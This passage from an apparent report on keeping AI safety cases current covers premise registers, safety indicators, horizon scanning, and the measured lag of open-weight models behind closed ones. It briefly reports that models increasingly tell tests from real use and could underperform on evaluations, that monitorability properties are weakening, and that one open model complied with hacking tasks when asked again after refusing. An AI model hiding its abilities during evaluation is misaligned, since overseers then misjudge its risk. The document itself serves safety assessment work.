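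Some failures in a safety case need no repair. Kelly and McDermid give the example of a nuclear reactor's shutdown system that must respond within 5 seconds. Analysis of the code gives a worst case of 2.7 seconds, and the slowest response in tests is 2.4 seconds. If engineers then find a flaw in the analysis tool, the tests still support the claim. Two lines of argument give this protection only if the same failure cannot break both. Claims A and C share the premise about attackers' means, so its failure could break both, even though one describes a barrier in the software and the other a barrier at the DNA supplier.

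ASEMS has a broader rule that if new evidence undermines an accepted argument, people should question the validity of the whole safety case, and may even have to take the system out of service. Following the register's links to find the affected claims is quicker, but it misses any claim whose link was never recorded. The broader rule is safer for a new register, because nobody has tested its links.

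Software gives little help with external premises. In *Safety Case Maintenance*, Cârlan, Gallina and Soima reviewed 26 approaches published between 2000 and 2020 and found none that handled a change in contextual assumptions. Engineers had to check by hand every argument that depended on the assumption. Fifteen of the approaches found only the directly affected parts of a safety case, and most flagged parts that a change had not damaged. Too many false alarms can be dangerous. Kelly and McDermid describe how train drivers may come to cancel a warning buzzer by instinct if it sounds too often, and a reviewer could start to clear flags the same way.

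Later work has automated more of the process. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) describes monitors that can reopen claims during operation, but they check a different kind of assumption, about sensor data and control loops, which a machine can measure.

Jaradat and Graydon (2014), in *An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change*, propose a simpler method, which would suit a register better. Each piece of evidence would have a list of its inputs and their version numbers, so a program could flag evidence that used an old version. If the developer repeated the interviews about attackers, the program would flag every risk estimate that used the March answers. Jaradat and Graydon had not built or tested the tool when they proposed it.

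### Safety performance indicators

Makers of self-driving vehicles have a more developed way to connect measurements to claims. According to *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), UL 4600, a safety standard for these vehicles, takes its definition of a safety case from the MoD and adds long lists of prompts to make developers consider exceptional operating conditions. It also requires safety performance indicators. Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues explain in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) that each indicator belongs to a particular claim and compares a measured quantity with a threshold. The claim is false if the quantity crosses the threshold, but it may also be false if the quantity does not, because an indicator catches only some of the ways a claim can fail.

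*Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) adds a third element, exposure, which is the period or number of events that the measurement covers. One of its indicators for self-taxiing aircraft allows at most one sideways runway overrun in a million taxi operations. Without the exposure, "no overruns" could describe a million operations or ten. For the same reason, the DNA entry specifies the size of the test, 100 orders, as well as the threshold of 95 stopped orders.

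Indicators can be lagging, like a count of accidents, or leading, like a count of near misses that often come before accidents. Under UL 4600, lagging indicators alone are not enough. This matters even more for a rare catastrophe, where the first lagging signal might be the attack itself. Test orders for DNA are a leading indicator, because they can reveal weak screening before anyone exploits it.

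Risk can also grow while results stay good. Denney and Pai describe "practical drift", in which operators gradually relax safety measures to improve performance and, because nothing goes wrong, do not notice that their safety margin has shrunk. They compare it to driving with the flow of traffic above the speed limit. DNA suppliers could drift like this if they shortened their checks to ship orders faster. The premise would then be getting weaker, even though a year without an incident would make it look stronger.

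*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses these indicators in its "continuous-evolution pattern" for AI safety cases. The pattern's top claim is that a system remains acceptably safe after a particular update. The developer supports this by showing that it followed a formal change procedure, that the new version did no worse than the old one on safety tests, and that the indicators stayed within preset limits. The evidence has timestamps and links to earlier versions, and an audit trail shows who approved the revised case.

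The pattern deals with changes to the system, such as retraining or new tools. To extend it to the outside world, the developer replaces the update with an event, so that the claim becomes "the system remains acceptably safe after the release of this open-weight model". The system has not changed, so the developer has to compare the world before and after the release, rather than two versions of the system. This means repeating the risk estimate with the open-weight model included. Lee and colleagues have not shown how their pattern performs in practice, since their case study, on evaluating bids for government contracts, uses a different one.

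Ratiu and colleagues also propose "meta" indicators, which check whether the ordinary ones work. One detects losses that happen without any warning from the lower-level indicators. Another detects when an indicator is violated again before staff have finished analysing the previous violations, which means the team is overloaded. A third detects violations that continue after the response. They describe their set as incomplete and have yet to validate it, but all three checks would be easy to run on a register with a good history.

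### How quickly a set of premises decays

A safety case can become unreliable quickly even if each premise seems fairly secure. Suppose its conclusion depends on ten premises, each with a 10% chance of failing within a year, and that the failures are independent. The chance that all ten still hold after a year is 0.9^10, or about 35%. After one quarter it is 0.9^2.5, or about 77%, which leaves about a 23% chance that at least one has failed.

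More generally, if each of n premises has a yearly chance q of failing, the chance that all of them hold for t years is

P = (1 − q)^(nt)

With ten premises that each have a 10% chance of failing within a year, the chance of at least one failure reaches 10% after about five weeks and 50% after about eight months. For the developer to be 90% sure that all ten will hold for a year, each could have only about a 1% chance of failing in that time. If the three worked entries are independent, the chance that all three hold for a year is 0.85 × 0.40 × 0.70, or about 24%. This is lower than the chance for the ten premises because one of the entries has only a 40% chance of holding.

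However, outside-world premises are rarely independent. A capable new open-weight model would directly threaten the premise about other models. It might also help untrained people do work that used to need training and help buyers disguise their DNA orders.

The ten premises would be linked if one event with a 5% yearly chance could break all of them together, with separate causes bringing each premise's total chance of failing to the same 10% as before. The chance that all ten hold for the year would then rise from 35% to 55%, because more of the failures would happen at the same time. But the chance that at least five fail in the same year would rise from about 0.16% to 5%, roughly thirty times as high. Treating the failures as independent therefore overstates the chance that at least one premise fails and badly understates the chance that several fail together, which is when backup arguments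 are least likely to help. The register should note which entries share a possible cause, so that the developer checks all of them if that cause occurs.

### Which premises to watch most closely

A developer cannot give every premise equal attention, but it can rank them by how likely each is to fail, how long a failure would go unnoticed, and how much harm it could do in the meantime. Multiplying the three gives a rough estimate of expected harm. The table below does this for the worked entries. Its delays and harm figures are invented, and the harm figures are relative to the DNA premise.

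| Premise | Chance of failing in a year | Months unnoticed | Harm per month | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers' means | 15% | 12 | 3 | 5.4 |
| Other models | 60% | 0.5 | 2 | 0.6 |
| DNA screening | 30% | 1.5 | 1 | 0.45 |

The premise about attackers is the least likely to fail, but it has by far the highest product because all three claims depend on it and attackers hide what they can do, which delays detection. Noticing a failure after 6 months instead of 12 would reduce that product by 2.7, which is more than the developer could gain by making the other two premises certain to hold.

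These products depend on rough guesses, so small differences between them mean little. It also helps to ask how far each fact could move before the conclusion changed. *Using Sensitivity Analysis to Facilitate The Maintenance of Safety Cases* applies this idea to hardware failures by identifying the events that need to change least to push a system past its reliability target. The DNA premise may be more sensitive than it looks, because a fall in the share of dangerous orders stopped from 95% to 90% doubles the number that get through.

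### Do registers become paperwork?

Safety engineers have reason to worry that people will fill in a register and then ignore it. The British military's manual on air safety cases, MAA's *MASSC Issue 3*, has a chapter on common pitfalls that draws on the loss of a Nimrod, a Royal Air Force surveillance aircraft that caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the people preparing the Nimrod's safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because Nimrods had flown for 30 years, and that the work had become a paperwork exercise.

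The 2016 MoD list has some of the same problems. All eight assumptions have a confidence rating of "High". The project itself is the owner and only source of every entry. One assumption has a review date 11 months before the date it was added. This is limited evidence, since the list was new and dealt with routine matters such as site passes and meetings. Still, every entry has an owner, a source and a confidence rating, and none of these would help anyone decide whether the assumption was true.

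There is little evidence that a better form prevents this. More detailed fields may take longer to fill in without being filled in any better. It probably matters more whether anyone has the job of proving the entries wrong. In principle, ASEMS requires projects to challenge the evidence and arguments throughout a system's life "in an attempt to refute them". A developer could ask someone other than the owner to spend a day trying to disprove each high-ranking premise before its review date, and to record what they tried.

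Developers can also use the confidence figures to check the register itself. If it has ten independent premises, each with a 10% yearly chance of failing, about one should fail each year. The chance of no failures in three years is 0.9^30, or about 4%. If a register shows no failures after three years, the explanation may be luck, overly pessimistic estimates, or a shared cause of failure that the owners overlooked, but the developer should first find out whether anyone has been checking the premises.

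## Horizon scanning for changes that no one is yet measuring

An indicator can detect only the kinds of failure that someone thought of in advance. In the worked register, the developer checks DNA screening by sending test orders to suppliers. If a company began selling a cheap machine that makes DNA at home, suppliers would still block the test orders and the indicator would not change, even though dangerous buyers would no longer need the suppliers.

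Horizon scanning can catch developments that monitoring misses because nobody has chosen an indicator for them. *The Futures Toolkit* (2024), a guide from Britain's Government Office for Science, recommends collecting "weak signals of change" as well as emerging trends. A weak signal is an early, ambiguous hint, such as a single experiment or an odd new product. A scan produces unrelated items that people have to interpret, rather than a number they can compare with last quarter's. When a scan turns up something important and measurable, the developer should give it an indicator so that noticing it no longer depends on luck.

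### The steps of a scan

A scan starts with a scoping question. GO-Science gives the example of choosing between the future of the car, of transport and of mobility, where a scan limited to the car would miss wider changes in how people travel. GO-Science recommends looking 10 or 20 years ahead, which is far too long for a safety case that holds for a few months. The developer in the worked example might ask what could make a biological attack easier for an untrained person within a year. "Which new models could help with biology?" would be too narrow, because it leaves out laboratories for hire.

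GO-Science suggests starting with no more than ten scanners from varied backgrounds. They can interview experts and search academic papers, trade journals, newspapers, blogs and social media, including sources in other languages. They can also read other organisations' scans, which is quick, but those scans are always out of date. GO-Science advises counting how many items are political, economic, social, technological, legal or environmental, to check that technology is not crowding out the rest. This is a danger for AI developers because attackers' motives, police budgets and rivals' release policies can all change without any new technology.

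Each scanner then writes one page a week on a single development, explaining what it is, how it relates to the question and why it matters. Ten people produce 60 pages in six weeks. The government's template for these pages, *Horizon Scanning* (2024), has spaces for the likely scale of impact, the certainty of the outcome, the time horizon and the sources. A safety case also needs spaces for the premise affected and the decision taken, which the template lacks.

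GO-Science wants scanners to include items that seem irrelevant at first, so filtering happens later, in a workshop. The group scores each item from 1 to 5 for likelihood and for impact, and picks perhaps four to eight drivers of change for the final report. The scoring grid classes unlikely events with a high impact as "medium to low risks", which is too reassuring for a safety case about rare catastrophes, although GO-Science advises covering some of these events anyway.

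People can also discard an item because it seems to belong to somebody else's field. Dewar and colleagues give the example of Swiss watchmakers, who by their account made the first digital watch, dismissed it as a curiosity with little bearing on their profession, and lost their dominance to Japan. Someone who knows the subject should therefore review the items kept at the workshop and some of those discarded. They should read the original source and assess whether the development is real, how soon it could matter and who could use it.

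The next step is to compare each item with the register. An item that matches no listed premise may still be important, because it may reveal an unstated one. Dewar and colleagues recommend using assumptions to look for threatening changes, and changes to look for missing assumptions.

Finally, someone has to decide what to do, because nobody could have set a trigger for a development they didn't know about. The table shows four invented findings for the worked example.

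| Finding | Premise affected | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| A laboratory starts running experiments for anonymous customers | Attackers' means | Reopen the case | Attackers may still lack training, but they can now hire people who have it |
| A free tool splits one question among several companies' models | Other models | Add an indicator | The current test scores each model separately |
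| A government plans to close its biological crime unit | None listed | Add a premise and an indicator | The case relied on police following up suspicious orders, but did not state this |
| A paper describes a cheaper way to make DNA | DNA screening | Do nothing until June 2027 | The method has worked in only one laboratory |

The first finding leaves the premise literally true, so an owner who checked only the wording would have taken no action. The last decision needs a record as much as the others do, so that a later scanner who finds a second laboratory using the method can see that this was the evidence missing when the decision was made.

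### RAND's thirty-year sleep

When Dewar and colleagues applied assumption-based planning to Army 21, the US Army's long-range planning exercise, they needed a list of things that could plausibly change over 25 to 30 years. They feared that experts would simply extend current trends, so they used an unusual form of the Delphi method. In the standard method, panel members answer several rounds of questions separately so that no dominant member can sway the others.

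The panellists had to imagine that they had just woken from a 30-year sleep, knowing only that there had been no major nuclear war. Their task was to guess the Army's roles, missions and way of fighting, assuming that these suited the new world. Before answering, they could ask ten yes-or-no questions, none of which could depend on the answer to another. The yes-or-no rule pushed them to ask about concrete events. The researchers wanted only the questions, because people ask about what they think might have changed.

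In the first round, each panellist wrote ten questions alone. In the second, everyone saw the whole list and wrote a new set of ten. In the third, each panellist ranked their own questions and explained how the answers would affect the Army's way of fighting. Sixteen people began and 14 finished. All were at RAND, though almost half were serving officers on a fellowship there.

The researchers then discussed which of these possible changes would break which of the Army's 23 assumptions, and carried four pairs forward.

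| What the Army assumed | What the panel wanted to know |
|---|---|
| It will keep a primary role in maintaining global stability | Is the United States still the world's policeman? |
| The United States will at least roughly match any enemy in surveillance, long-range weapons and mobility | Does any country have forces that could threaten the United States or its policies? |
| The planned way of fighting will cover most Army operations | Has the Army taken on more missions at home? |
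| Its long-range weapons will be effective | Have there been breakthroughs in weapons, propulsion or transport? |

Each pair also had a second question to make the alternative future more specific. For the first pair, this question was whether the United Nations had become a cohesive body with enough military strength to enforce sanctions.

For each assumption, participants at a later workshop described a world in which it had failed and looked for signs that would warn of the failure. Signs were fairly easy to find for the weapons assumption, because rivals demonstrate new technology in public and then take a roughly predictable time to put it into service. They were much harder to find for the assumption about the Army's role in the world. The UN might step into several conflicts without becoming the world's policeman, and participants could not name any single event that would settle the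 matter. Developers should expect the same difference, because a new model has a release date and a test score but a slow change in how seriously governments take biological crime does not.

The exercise also shows the risk of ranking changes by likelihood. The Army had once assumed that it would keep large forces in Europe. Dewar and colleagues list several ways this could have changed. An enemy could have overrun Europe, the Europeans could have asked the Army to leave, American voters could have forced a withdrawal, or the threat could have disappeared. The threat did disappear, which they remark nobody would have identified as the most plausible of these. A planner who recorded only the most likely way for each assumption to fail would have watched for the wrong event. Dewar and colleagues therefore wanted planners to record as many of the ways as possible.

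Their panel was small and came from one institution, and the people who had run the survey also did the matching, which Dewar and colleagues accept introduced some bias. GO-Science now recommends a mixed panel of about the same size, 12 to 16 people, and allows three to six months for a Delphi survey. A short-lived safety case like DeepMind's could expire before such a survey finished. A developer could shorten the imaginary sleep to one year and run the rounds over a week or two. Useful questions might be "Can a stranger hire a laboratory without proving who they are?" or "Has any large DNA supplier gone out of business?"

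### Who scans for AI developments now

The broadest regular survey of AI risks is the *International AI Safety Report*, which governments set up after a summit in 2023. The first edition came out in January 2025. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), the first of two shorter updates, explains that yearly publication was too slow because significant changes can happen within months or even weeks. The updates came out on 15 October and 25 November (Australian Government, *First key update*, 2025; *Second key update*, 2025), and the second full edition followed in February (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The gaps between publications have therefore ranged from about six weeks to almost nine months.

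More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition of the International AI Safety Report. It synthesises existing research, so it can only cover developments that have already appeared in the research literature. The list of changes since the previous edition is the most useful part for a register. For example, Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. In the worked register, the premise about other models relies on a biology test, so the premise's owner should ask whether a model could do worse on that test than it would when helping an attacker.

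AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on two years of the institute's own tests of more than 30 systems. *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) dates the report to 18 December 2025, and AISI seems not to have published a second edition by early December 2026. The report is closer to monitoring than to scanning, because it plots measures that AISI had already chosen, and AISI warns against reading it as a forecast. That warning was justified, because the report's estimate that the length of hacking task models could complete was doubling roughly every eight months was soon out of date. By about May 2026, AISI had posted on its website that the doubling had sped up and that recent models had exceeded its earlier trends.

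AISI has also provided a good example of a scan that led to monitoring. In May 2026 it published an outlook on how human oversight of AI systems could erode. It then began to track the properties that oversight depends on each time it tested a new model before release. In December, about seven months after the outlook, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported the first measurements, which showed that many of these properties were weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated.

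Several other organisations publish surveys. A United Nations scientific panel's preliminary report, released on 1 July 2026, warned that clear evidence about AI may come too late to act on, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), whose writing group is based in China, is the first in a planned yearly series. It assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. A scanner who relies on official incident reports will therefore learn little about most of these countries. Benaich (2026), in *The State of AI Report 2026*, writes as an investor and covers research, industry and politics. Benaich also makes predictions each year and later grades them, a practice official scanners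 would do well to copy.

| Publication | Latest edition | How often | Organised by |
|---|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report* | February 2026 | Yearly, with two updates in 2025 | Type of risk |
| AISI's trends report | December 2025 | Apparently once so far | Ability tested |
| UN panel's report | July 2026 | One preliminary report | Seven subject areas |
| World Internet Conference report | November 2026 | Planned yearly | Risks and countries' readiness |
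| *State of AI Report* | October 2026 | Yearly, now in its ninth edition | Main stories of the year |

None of these publications links its findings to the premises of a particular safety case. Few developers have published a list of their premises, so each developer has to match the findings to its own. Some scanning also happens out of public view. GO-Science's *Futures, Foresight and Emerging Technologies* describes a government team that scans for emerging technologies and is building a web application where civil servants can see its data. AI developers may have similar teams, but there is little public evidence of them.

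### How well scanning works

The best evidence comes from nature conservation, which began regular scanning after failing to anticipate a problem. In 2006 President George W. Bush announced a biofuels programme, and the European Union adopted similar policies. Conservationists had not discussed the possible environmental costs, which became apparent only much later. *Conservation issues on the horizon* (Applied Ecologists Blog, 2019) reports that this bothered the ecologist Bill Sutherland, since it seemed that conservationists could have foreseen the problem if they had been looking. The first global conservation scan followed in 2009 and identified 15 little-known issues.

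In *Ten years on*, Sutherland, Fleishman and colleagues (2019) used scientific papers and the news to check what had become of the 15 issues after a decade. Five, including microplastic pollution and synthetic meat, had become widely important. Six had moderate effects, one had low effects, and three had not emerged. The hit rate is 73% (11 of 15) if moderate effects count as hits and 33% (5 of 15) if they do not. The false alarm rate is 20% if only the three issues that had not emerged count as false alarms.

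These figures are encouraging, but some of the people who ran the scan also graded it, and they had no comparison group. A list of 15 issues put together quickly might have done nearly as well. Bias from the participants' own expertise seems a less serious worry, because *Ten Years On* found little evidence that it influenced which topics were chosen over a decade of scans.

A good warning can also look like a false alarm if people act on it and prevent the harm. In 2016 the conservation scan flagged unregulated fishing in the central Arctic, which international agreements then partly averted. Mongabay's *15 forces that could reshape conservation in the next 10 years* (2025) argues that scanning should improve preparedness rather than accuracy. That is reasonable, but preparedness is much harder to score, and an organisation could use it to excuse bad guesses. For a safety case, a fairer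 test is whether each finding led to a decision that made sense given the evidence available at the time.

The hit rate also leaves out the developments that the scanners missed. Two teams scanning separately can estimate how many there are. Suppose one team finds 20 relevant developments, the other finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The second team has found half of the first team's items, so it has probably found about half of all relevant developments, which puts the total at about 30. Together the teams have found 25, leaving about 5 that both missed. The number missed is probably higher, because both teams will tend to notice the same obvious developments.

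Language models could make scanning cheaper, but so far there is better evidence that they can sort documents than that they can spot what matters. *BackTrend* (2026) tested seven systems on predicting weak signals in science, using reference answers reconstructed by working backwards. The systems scored between 8.4% and 18.5% on a measure of how much of the reference set their top ten predictions covered. All seven were better at predicting emerging problems than emerging solutions. This matters for safety because the development that invalidates a premise is often a new solution, such as a cheaper method or a more convenient tool.

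These scores are low, but current models may do better. The strongest system was a DeepSeek model from May 2025, which is old by the standards of December 2026. Some of the predictions marked wrong may also have been real signals missing from the reference set. However, *BackTrend* found that more elaborate systems did not clearly tend to do better, and agents that could run long web searches did not consistently beat plain models. It would be unwise to assume, without testing, that a newer model has solved the problem.

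Sorting is more promising. *Horizon Scans can be accelerated using novel information retrieval* (2025) found that using language models to decide which documents to keep improved work savings by a further 18% to 41% on the hardest collections. The paper calls for trials in less controlled conditions and a more reliable rule for when people can stop reading a list that software has sorted by relevance. Until such a rule exists, a developer could have someone read a random sample of the rejected documents each month. If 2 documents in a sample of 100 matter and the software rejected 5,000, it has probably discarded about 100 that a scanner should have seen.

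## Tracking what freely downloadable models can do

The abilities of open-weight models are among the easier outside facts to measure, because anyone can download a model and test it. They matter to almost every developer that hosts a model behind safeguards, because the developer assumes that people blocked by its safeguards cannot get equally good help elsewhere. If that assumption is false, the safeguards can work as intended and still prevent no attacks.

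A developer that hosts its model can monitor use, screen requests, ban users, fix weaknesses and withdraw the model. It loses these options once it releases the weights. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, found that the remaining safeguards were little obstacle. DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, refused a few of the hacking tasks but complied when AISI asked again.

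### Lower marginal risk, higher absolute risk

In the earlier hospital example, a hosted model raised 200 criminal groups' chance of a successful break-in from 5% to 6%, which added 2 break-ins a year. Suppose that without its safeguards the model would have raised the chance to 15%, and that another developer then releases an open-weight model as useful as that unprotected version. Every group now has a 15% chance, whether or not the hosted model exists. The hosted model's marginal risk falls from 2 break-ins a year to zero, while the absolute risk to hospitals rises from 12 to 30. (All these numbers are invented.)

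A safety case should report total risk as well as marginal risk. If a developer reports only marginal risk, its product can appear to have improved in a year when hospitals suffered serious harm.

The example leaves out defenders, who can download the model too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used the Chinese model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach involving OpenAI. Hugging Face's head, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic, thinks this is overstated because a hospital can't change its tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can.

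In a July 2026 statement, Anthropic worried that biology would favour attackers, since defending against a new virus takes years even in the best case. Anthropic sells closed models, so it has a commercial interest in the debate over open ones, although the statement opposes banning them. The balance between attackers and defenders probably differs between fields, so a developer should not assume that help for defenders cancels out help for attackers.

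### Measuring the lag in months

People usually describe how far open models trail closed ones as a length of time. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, calculates it as

lag = D − T

where D is the date an open model comes out and T is the earliest date on which a closed model had reached at least the same score.

For example, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged the model's hacking ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 on 5 February, so the lag was 131 days, or 4.3 months. The table gives the same calculation for three other comparisons, using release dates from Epoch AI, a research organisation. The Intelligence Index is the company Artificial Analysis's combined score on many tests.

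| What GLM-5.2 was compared on | Closed model it matched | Release of that model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index | GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | 3.4 months |
| CAISI's hacking tests | Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 4.3 months |
| CAISI's tests of overall ability | GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 6.1 months |
| AISI's simulated networks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 6.7 months |

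The same model is three to seven months behind, depending on the test, so a register entry that gives a lag without naming the test is too vague to check.

The lag also grows between releases. Kimi K2.6, an open model released on 20 April 2026, scores 151.6 on Epoch AI's combined index of ability. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, scores 153.5, so Kimi K2.6 was at least 153 days behind on its first day. By 28 May it was at least 191 days behind, and so were open models as a whole if nobody had released a better one by then. To allow for this, Epoch AI calculates the lag for each day in a period and averages the results.

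The measured lag also depends on what counts as a match, because the scores are uncertain. Epoch AI resamples its test results many times, recalculates the scores each time, and counts an open model as having caught up if it scores higher in at least 5% of the samples. This gives an average lag of four months for January to May 2026. Requiring the open model's best estimate to be higher would give an average of six months.

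The cautious choice depends on the argument. If a developer's safety case assumes that no open model equals its own, the developer should use the lenient rule, because it will then learn sooner that the premise may have failed. A developer that wants to argue that its model adds no risk because an open one is just as good should use the strict rule.

### Estimates from 2026

In February, the second International AI Safety Report (Bengio et al.) put the lag at less than one year. The later estimates all fall within that limit, from CAISI (2026) on DeepSeek V4 Pro in May to an October finding on hacking from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

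| Source | Month | What it covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | May | DeepSeek V4 Pro, overall ability | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May | Best open models since January, overall ability | 4 months, or 6 under the strict rule |
| AISI | July | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI | July | GLM-5.2, overall ability | About 6 months |
| Epoch AI | October | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6 to 7 months |

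"Less than one year" was accurate, but it is too coarse for a safety case that may hold for only a few months. It is also unclear whether the lag is shrinking. For hacking, AISI's newer range is shorter than the 6 to 10 months it had measured for open models released between January and September 2025. But for overall ability, Epoch AI's average rose from the three months it had found for January 2023 to October 2025.

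Part of the disagreement may come from the choice of benchmarks. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of about 4 to 6 months on public ones and 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. Epoch AI suggests that developers of open models may tune them more aggressively to public benchmarks. It also notes that leading companies do not always release their best models. Both factors would make the true lag longer than public scores imply.

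Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched in July, compares very differently with leading closed models depending on the ability tested. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it had beaten Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding, the work of building what users see on a website. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published a week after the launch, included a test in which models had to turn 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser into working attacks. Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the leading closed models did so for 20 of the flaws on average.

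Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average on The Last Ones, the weakly defended network that Claude Mythos Preview had been the first to take over in April. The leading closed models averaged 28.5, but Kimi K3 did complete the network in one of its ten attempts. A developer's premise that no open model could do this would therefore have failed after about three months, although a premise that no open model could do it reliably could have been kept.

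Moonshot AI followed with Kimi K3.1 Pro in October. According to Willison (*Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026), it scored 55 on the Intelligence Index, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 on 58 and ahead of Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, all on 53. By early December it trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points, according to EconoTimes (*Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level*, 2026). The same article reports that on a different index it had reached the level of a closed American model within 93 days.

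Newer closed models may explain the wider gap, but the index may also have changed. Claude Fable 5 scored 60 in June and its successor, Fable 5.1, scored only 53 in October, so the index had evidently changed once already that year. Anyone tracking the lag with such an index should recalculate the scores of old and new models together each time.

General scores may also mislead anyone assessing a particular danger. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that Moonshot AI cut hacking data before releasing the weights. The model could therefore match the frontier at ordinary work but be well behind it at hacking, at least until somebody trains it further.

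Moonshot AI offered both models through its own servers before publishing the weights, with a planned interval of 11 days for Kimi K3 and 12 days for K3.1 Pro. A developer can use this time to test a model before the release becomes irreversible, but the worked register's test of what people can do with both models together takes six weeks. The developer would need a faster preliminary version of that test, or would have to act on the general scores. It cannot rely on a government to have done the work either, since The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary reviews of hacking risk do not yet seem to cover open models.

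### How easily the comparison changes

*Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (Garg, Gottumukkala and colleagues, 2026) shows how much results can depend on the scoring. The study tested 19 open and 7 closed models, including another autumn release, Large 4 from the French company Mistral. In the defensive task it used, each model reads a report about an attack, searches a network's logs for traces of it and writes a rule to detect it. The original benchmark allows 70 messages per task, and a model that runs out scores zero even for the stages it has completed.

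With a limit of 70 messages, the best open model led the best closed one by 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, far too little to separate them. With a limit of 300, the open model GLM-5.3-flash scored highest, at 0.74, while Claude Opus 5 scored 0.69 and Mistral Large 4 scored 0.68. But in another full run with the 300-message limit, GLM-5.3-flash scored 0.70, which would have put it third. Garg and colleagues conclude only that the leading open and closed models are about equal on this task.

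Garg and colleagues then rescored the same runs using different criteria. For the stage where models identify the attackers' techniques, the benchmark gives credit for a correct technique anywhere in a model's output and doesn't penalize wrong ones. On this measure, the median open model scored 0.63 and the median closed model 0.43. When Garg and colleagues counted only the techniques that a model included in its final rule, the closed median rose to 0.70 and the open median stayed at 0.63. For the stage where models search the logs, the benchmark checks whether at least two searches returned anything, and open models led 0.92 to 0.80. When Garg and colleagues instead checked whether the model had tested the search it submitted, closed models led 0.96 to 0.84.

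These figures are medians, but an attacker needs only one good model. The best open and best closed models were within 0.04 of each other on each of the new measures. It is therefore better for a safety case to compare the best models than the typical ones, and to score the finished product, which is what an attacker would use.

The lag also differs by ability. Epoch AI found that open models were about seven months behind in understanding photographs of furniture assembly, while *VANTAGE-Bench* (Bhat, Nayyar and colleagues, 2026) found them ahead at locating objects in images. A published average therefore cannot replace a test of the ability that the safety case is about.

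A model's release-day score also goes out of date, because people can fine-tune an open model (train it further on their own examples) and add tools, such as the attack software that undid Booz Allen's ranking. Fine-tuning on suitable examples might also restore some of the hacking skill that Moonshot AI tried to leave out. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models it tested, and thinks it probably underestimated them slightly. The owner of a premise about open models should therefore retest the strongest model every few months, even if nobody has released a better one.

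The cost of using a given ability also falls. AISI compared DeepSeek V4-Pro with Claude Opus 4.5, released five months earlier, on hacking tasks that both models always solved. At advertised prices, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro cost $0.28. An attacker who could afford 100 attempts with Opus 4.5 could afford more than 4,000 with V4-Pro, although the lag in ability would be the same. Hardware still imposes some limit. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* download page lists 2.8 trillion parameters, which would need 2.8 terabytes of memory at one byte each, so most people would have to rent servers to run it. But Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a home computer matched the frontier within a year.

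Finally, an open model can lag behind closed ones and still be capable enough to do harm. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could build working attacks from security fixes that Firefox's makers had published but not yet sent to users. It did this for six releases at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. At the time, GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind the frontier in hacking. A register therefore needs the open model's absolute score on the relevant test as well as its lag.

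### Competitor clauses in developers' policies

Until February 2026, Anthropic's safety policy committed the company to reducing the absolute risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever other developers did. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026; version 3.4 took effect in July) separates what the company will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it cannot commit to the industry-wide recommendations alone.

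The policy allows marginal risk analysis, which means arguing that Anthropic's systems add relatively little to "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems". If Anthropic judges that the absolute risk from the whole industry is high, and relies partly on this argument to go ahead, it must also describe in its regular Risk Reports how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how the comparison affected its assessment, what benefits it expects from continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

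Normally the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide. But if the argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must approve the report. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if its marginal contribution is small. That should prevent the one-sided accounting in the hospital example.

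An appendix adds three commitments that depend on what competitors do:

- If Anthropic has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained.
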